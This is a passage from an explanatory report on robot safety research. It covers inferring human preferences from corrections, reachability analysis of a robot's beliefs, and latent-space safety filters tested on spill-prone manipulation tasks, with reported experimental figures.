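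Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) found in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that better learning models did not remove this ambiguity. They placed a cup beside a laptop and tried to teach a simulated robot to avoid only the laptop. When they taught it by moving the robot, none of their four models could tell which object mattered. When they kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, one model learned a preference close to the correct one. That model relied on hand-written descriptions of how the robot's hand relates to each object. The researchers generated all the examples themselves, so whether ordinary users would choose informative ones is untested.

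### When the model of the person is wrong

A low β is also ambiguous, because it may mean either that a feature is missing or that people do not choose their actions as the noisily rational model assumes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell which. In one test, they asked people to demonstrate keeping a cup close to the table, a feature the arm had. By the arm's definition, the best path drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and the arm could not clearly identify what they wanted from a single demonstration, only from all 12 combined.

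The noisily rational model is still a reasonable starting point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that this model is robust to a range of specific errors about how people behave, whereas a model that assumes people act optimally is robust to none. But how people correct robots also depends on things the dissertation's models leave out.

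*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Yale, 2025) reports a study in which 60 people supervised a robot arm placing shapes into holes. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. People failed to correct 11% of the less competent arm's errors, compared with 3% of the competent arm's. They also interrupted 10% of the competent arm's successful attempts, compared with 2% of the less competent arm's. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard.

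An arm that uses the rule from chapter 8 learns nothing when nobody pushes it, so a missed correction leaves its error in place without reinforcing it. An unnecessary correction, however, changes its weights. Chapter 9 treats wasted effort as a sign of a missing feature, so it depends on effort being informative. Wang and colleagues found that people who pushed harder made more precise corrections, but the relationship was weak and varied with how the arm moved. Their study had only ten people in each condition, and some of the statistical tests treated repeated trials by the same person as independent, which can make results look more certain than they are.

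*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), a later Yale study that Tesca Fitzgerald also worked on, makes a weaker assumption about corrections. It assumes only that the corrected path is better than what the robot was about to do, and it also learns from when the person steps in. Across 876 corrections from 120 people, comparing the paths was particularly good for inferring the person's goal, and the timing was good for predicting when they would intervene. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. But the system searches for the goal on a fixed grid of positions, so other kinds of preference would still fall outside its hypothesis space.

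### Asking, or adding a feature

Bobu's group at MIT has since given each feature its own β. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note that people whose demonstrations pass a laptop at widely varying distances may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the cup. In the model, each feature's effect on behaviour depends on its β multiplied by its weight, so a β of zero and a weight of zero give identical predictions, and more of the same data can't separate them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences, describes a related problem with the overall scale of rewards and noise. Bobu and colleagues had addressed the scale problem in 2020 by fixing the length of θ.

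In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot picks out the features that vary more than they would if people were attending to them, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, this recovered people's preferences better than asking random questions or collecting more demonstrations without guidance. But the robot can ask only about features on its list, so it would not have discovered that distance from the woman's body was missing.

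Chapter 9 suggests switching to a richer hypothesis space when β is low for every θ. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) does something similar with spoken corrections. A language model checks whether the robot's current features explain what the person said, and proposes a new feature if they do not. This could let the robot learn what the person wanted instead of just learning less from the correction. The robot also then relies on the language model to judge whether an existing feature explains the correction well enough. Estimates of β get this wrong when features are correlated.

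## Analysing what a robot can learn, from the dissertation to the Carnegie Mellon lab

The robots described so far revise their beliefs after a person has acted. In chapters 6 and 7 of the dissertation, Bajcsy and colleagues compute in advance how those beliefs could change over the next few seconds. To do this, they apply reachability analysis to what the robot believes as well as to where people can go.

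### Ruling out only unlikely actions

Chapter 6, written with Somil Bansal, Ellis Ratner, Tomlin and Dragan, combines the forward reachable set with a probabilistic human model. The robot rules out very unlikely actions, treats the rest as equally possible, and computes where the person could go with those actions.

How likely an action is depends on the robot's estimate of where the person is going, which changes as the person moves. Suppose someone going to door B would step left 60% of the time, someone going to door A would do so 1% of the time, and the robot rules out actions with a probability below 5%. While the two doors are equally likely, a left step has a probability of about 30%, so the robot has to allow for it. Once several steps towards A have raised the probability of A to 95%, the probability of a left step falls to about 4% and the robot rules it out. Using the starting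 odds throughout the forecast would in effect treat the person as picking a new door at random at every step. The team therefore adds the robot's belief about the destination to the state, so that the forecast updates the odds along each possible path.

In simulations of people walking to a known goal, some directly and some erratically, the predicted region covered about 45% of the full reachable set. That made it about twice as conservative as ordinary Bayesian prediction, but its accuracy fell less when people departed from the model. In a hardware test, a pedestrian walked to a point midway between the two goals in a wheeled robot's model. The robot collided with the pedestrian when it used the Bayesian prediction and steered around them when it used the new one. The new method's main drawback is the amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of goals because each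 one adds a dimension to the state.

### The time to learn

In chapter 7, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan, Tomlin and Dragan use a similar joint state to calculate when a robot could become sure of a person's goal. Let z stand for the person's position together with the robot's belief. The target is every z in which the robot gives the true goal a probability of at least 90%, wherever the person is standing. A function l(z) is zero or less inside the target and positive outside it. The team then works backwards from the end of the time horizon, where V equals l:

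V(z, t) = min{ l(z), min over u_H of V(f(z, u_H), t + 1) }

The function f updates the person's position and, by Bayes' rule, the robot's belief. The inner minimum selects the person's actions that make the robot certain soonest, as if the person were trying to help it learn. Replacing that minimum with a maximum models a person who hides their goal for as long as possible. The time to learn is the shortest horizon for which V is zero or less, and the two versions give its best and worst cases. Unlike in the collision game, the robot's control does not appear, because here the robot only watches.

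The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the action is under the true goal than under the alternative. In a constructed case with ten observations a second, the robot would need:

| Likelihood ratio of each action | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
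|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 observations (0.2 s) | 4 observations (0.4 s) |
| 1.5 | 6 observations (0.6 s) | 11 observations (1.1 s) |
| 1 | Never | Never |

If an obstructive person can always find an action that fits both goals equally well, the worst-case time for the robot to identify the person's goal is infinite. The team avoids this by allowing only actions that have at least a chosen probability under the person's true goal. This makes the worst case more useful, but the robot could take longer to understand someone who behaves more strangely than the designers allowed for.

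### When to commit to a left turn

In the main test, a simulated self-driving car has to turn left at a junction without traffic signals. An oncoming driver may go straight or turn left, and the car doesn't know which. The car could follow a path that avoids both possibilities throughout, but that is slow. A contingency planner avoids both only until a set branching time, then follows a plan that suits one of them. If it branches before the car knows the driver's goal, it may choose the wrong plan.

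The team set the branching time to the worst-case time to learn, using the longer of the two goals' times. They compared this planner with one that always branched after 0.33 seconds. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets for the clearance between the cars.

| Planner | Starting belief | Distance left to the robot's goal | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids both possibilities throughout | Not applicable | 6.88 m | 0.73 m (0.95) |
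| Fixed early branch | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m (0.21) |
| Fixed early branch | Uniform | 6.10 m | −0.76 m (1.19) |
| Fixed early branch | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m (0.99) |
| Worst-case time to learn | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m (0.77) |
| Worst-case time to learn | Uniform | 3.42 m | 0.55 m (0.77) |
| Worst-case time to learn | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m (0.88) |

A negative clearance means the cars overlapped. With a uniform starting belief, waiting for the worst-case time turned an average overlap into an average gap, and the car also finished closer to its goal. But the standard deviation of 0.77 metres is larger than the mean of 0.55, so the table does not show that every run was safe. The comparison also includes only one fixed branching time, and a later one might have worked just as well. The calculation at least gives designers a reason for choosing a particular time.

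### Noticing that the model is wrong

The same method can measure how quickly a robot could lose confidence in its model of a human. In a simulated bookstore, the robot assumes that a pedestrian is walking to the door. It starts by giving equal odds to a β of 1 and a β of 0, where 0 means that the assumed goal has no influence on the person. Even if the person moves in the most informative way possible, the robot needs between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to assign a 90% probability to β being 0. At the assumed speed of 0.6 metres per second, the person could walk between 0.5 and 1.6 metres in that time.

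The delay depends on the room. In the open space near the door, a person who isn't leaving can show it by walking away from the door. In a cramped corner, every move that avoids the furniture is also consistent with heading to the door. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that robots should be more careful around people in confined spaces. The delay also limits the protection in chapter 3, because a drone that infers β cannot react to a wrong model until it has enough evidence. Starting with more trust in the model lengthens the delay.

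The calculation also finds the behaviour that produces each extreme. In a simulated living room, a person walking directly to one of the goals would reveal it in 2.05 seconds. They could reveal it in 1.03 seconds by taking the route that made the goal clearest, or hide it for 3.08 seconds by zigzagging.

Another test used a robot that keeps a single estimate of a person's preferences, like the arm in chapter 8. If the robot first assumed that the person mainly wanted to avoid obstacles, it needed at least about 4.7 seconds to learn that they mainly wanted to reach their goal. The person had to walk around obstacles in either case, so their first steps seemed to confirm the robot's assumption. With a different starting estimate, it could learn any other preference in under 2.2 seconds.

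Each of these examples has only one or two unknowns, and the team leaves larger problems to approximate methods. The analysis also takes the hypothesis space as given. If the pedestrian in the earlier example were heading to a third door that the robot didn't know about, the analysis would show only how soon the robot could become certain of a wrong answer.

### The right notion of safety

Bajcsy responds to the dissertation's closing question about safety by proposing research on learning and coordination, large learned models, and perception, rather than by offering a definition. Bajcsy now leads the Interactive and Trustworthy Robotics Lab (Intent Lab) at Carnegie Mellon University, whose publications cover all three areas, though unevenly.

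In the area of learning and coordination, Bajcsy wanted robots to judge which human input to learn from, which to ignore and when to seek more. She also wanted them to avoid influencing people badly or pursuing their own objectives too "selfishly". Two papers from 2023 fit this area: *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, by Tian, Tomizuka, Dragan and Bajcsy, and *Deception Game*, by Haimin Hu, Zixu Zhang, Kensuke Nakamura, Bajcsy and Fisac. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, a 2025 paper from the lab by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, cites *Deception Game* with the paper behind chapter 7 of the dissertation as work on safety filters that use a belief instead of a perfectly known state. The connection between *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* and chapter 7 is an inference, based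 on the fact that both treat learning as something with dynamics.

For large learned models, the dissertation proposed collecting data on unusual human behaviour and detecting when a person behaves in ways that a neural network's training data doesn't cover. The lab's *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024), on detecting failures in trajectory prediction, is close to that plan. But much of the lab's later work on confidence is about models of objects and robot actions.

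The perception proposal is the closest to the lab's later work. Bajcsy suggested that robots could learn their own description of a situation from camera data, but warned that this description might leave out something important. In a handover, for example, it might include the position of a person's hand but not which way their body is facing. *What Matters to You? Towards Visual Representation Alignment for Robot Learning* (2024) belongs to this area, as does a series of papers on safety filters that work from images.

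### A safety filter that works from images

Nakamura and colleagues built a filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to write as equations, such as sweets spilling out of a bag. An encoder compresses camera images and readings of the arm's position into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. A transition model predicts how z will change after each robot action. Together, these two models form a world model. A classifier, ℓ(z), learns from labelled images to give positive values to safe states and negative values to failures.

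The filter then needs to know which states will lead to a failure whatever the robot does. If an arm yanks up the closed end of an open bag, the sweets will fall out even if it slows down a moment later. The calculation resembles the one for the backward reachable tube:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here a is the robot's action and z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts will follow. When V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a failure. The latent state in the hardware test contains 98,304 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the team approximates V by reinforcement learning. This is a form of trial and error, which here takes place inside the world model's predictions and not on the real arm.

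While the arm is working, the filter checks 15 proposed actions a second. Like the earlier safety monitor, it overrides only the dangerous ones. An action counts as dangerous here if V at the predicted next state is 0.3 or less.

The team trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of an arm handling an open bag of Skittles. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled sweets. They then tested the filter with a control policy trained on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. With a policy trained on careful demonstrations, one sweet fell out across 15 runs, with or without the filter.

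The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the transition model could not predict how the stiffer bags would move.

### What the guarantee no longer covers

The guarantee in the original collision game depends on a state, dynamics and definition of failure that engineers write down and can inspect. In the latent filter, the robot learns all three from data, and V is an approximation. An error in any of these four can make a dangerous action look safe. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances. They add that even an exact solution would protect the robot only within its own representation of the world.

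The approximation can still be good when the data cover the problem. In a simple driving simulation where the team could compute the right answer, the image-based filter avoided a crash from 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a filter given the exact state.

Unlike the collision game, the new equation has no term for a human's actions, so the filter accounts only for the robot's own. It provides no worst-case protection if someone knocks the arm or grabs the bag.

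Images can also omit information a robot needs to stay safe. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before it overheated. A filter with an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time. The camera-only filter often intervened early enough, but it had not learned that lifting the pan would help. After the team trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera, although its timing was still imprecise.

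In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. In more than half of the spills it caused, the camera-only model had rated a spill as unlikely just beforehand. Kim and colleagues corrected this by making the controller stop at a much lower predicted risk. It then spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle, close to the 12% target, but it also refused to tip an empty bottle 82% of the time. With a touch sensor, it refused only 40% of the time. The paper cites the dissertation's confidence-aware pedestrian work as a precedent for becoming more cautious when a model is unreliable. A temperature missing from the latent state is also like a feature missing from the hypothesis space of the robot arm in chapter 9, though this parallel is this report's inference.

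The later paper *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that an encoder trained to reconstruct images may discard safety information, so a filter can classify an unsafe situation as safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines the opposite error. When a latent state doesn't distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones, the filter has to refuse both. Using a latent state designed for safety roughly halved the number of safe actions the filter refused.

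### Adding uncertainty to the state

A world model can also be wrong about situations missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train several networks to predict the next latent state and use the difference between their predictions, u, as a measure of unfamiliarity. They add u to the state and count any state in which u exceeds a threshold as a failure, so the filter steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

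Seo and colleagues tested the new filter on a simulated arm that had to remove the middle block from a stack without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter and 20% with the new one. The share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%. They set the threshold with a statistical method that limits how often the filter raises a false alarm by mistaking a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one. The method does not limit how often the filter misses a danger, and they state that the filter cannot guarantee zero failures.

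Adding u to the state seems to derive from chapters 6 and 7, which add the robot's belief to the state, though this too is an inference from the mathematics. β falls only after a person has done something unexpected, whereas u can rise before the robot enters an unfamiliar situation. But u will be low if the networks agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) is closer to β, because its filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the robot then observes and becomes more cautious when they differ.

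### From human models to the open world

Bajcsy's descriptions of the lab's purpose have changed along with its methods. An undated and apparently older profile from the CMU Robotics Institute gives the goal as robots that "interact safely despite imperfect human models". The lab description on the institute's site also repeats the dissertation's coffee-mug example. In the institute's current profile, Bajcsy instead writes about "embodied AI agents" in the open world. The aims now include measuring a robot's confidence, preventing tearing, spilling and breaking, and aligning AI models with what users value.

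The question from the end of the dissertation remains open. In the abstract for a talk, Georgia Tech's *What Does Safety Mean for Generalist Robots?* (2026), Bajcsy calls robot safety "a nuanced concept" that people commonly equate with avoiding collisions. Bajcsy argues that a robot that can do many tasks should also recognise when it isn't confident about a request, handle objects gently and understand that overheating can burn or melt things. In May 2025, Lindahl (2025) reported a five-year grant from the US National Science Foundation for research on safety "beyond collision-avoidance", a phrase that also appears in the title of the dissertation's Part III.

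The clearest change is that the dissertation usually dealt with uncertainty in the robot's model of a person, while the work on latent filters deals with uncertainty in its model of the physical world. The person's role has changed too. In chapter 8, a person pushes the arm to correct it, but in the Skittles tests a person also steered the arm by remote control and the filter corrected them. People still decide what counts as a failure, however, and *AnySafe* (2025), from the same lab, lets a user add a new constraint by supplying an image of what the robot should avoid. The lab also still studies interaction directly, with papers in 2025 on how robots can safely influence people.

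Some of the lab's work now extends beyond robots. Bajcsy and Fisac wrote *Human–AI Safety: A Descendant of Generative AI and Control Systems Safety* in 2024, and both co-wrote *From Refusal to Recovery: A Control-Theoretic Approach to Generative AI Guardrails* (2026). Both titles indicate that the work draws on control theory, but neither mentions the dissertation. Lindahl (2025) reported in September that Bajcsy had won an award from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for work on making embodied AI more reliable. The report's examples include ground vehicles, robot arms and AI agents that act in digital environments.
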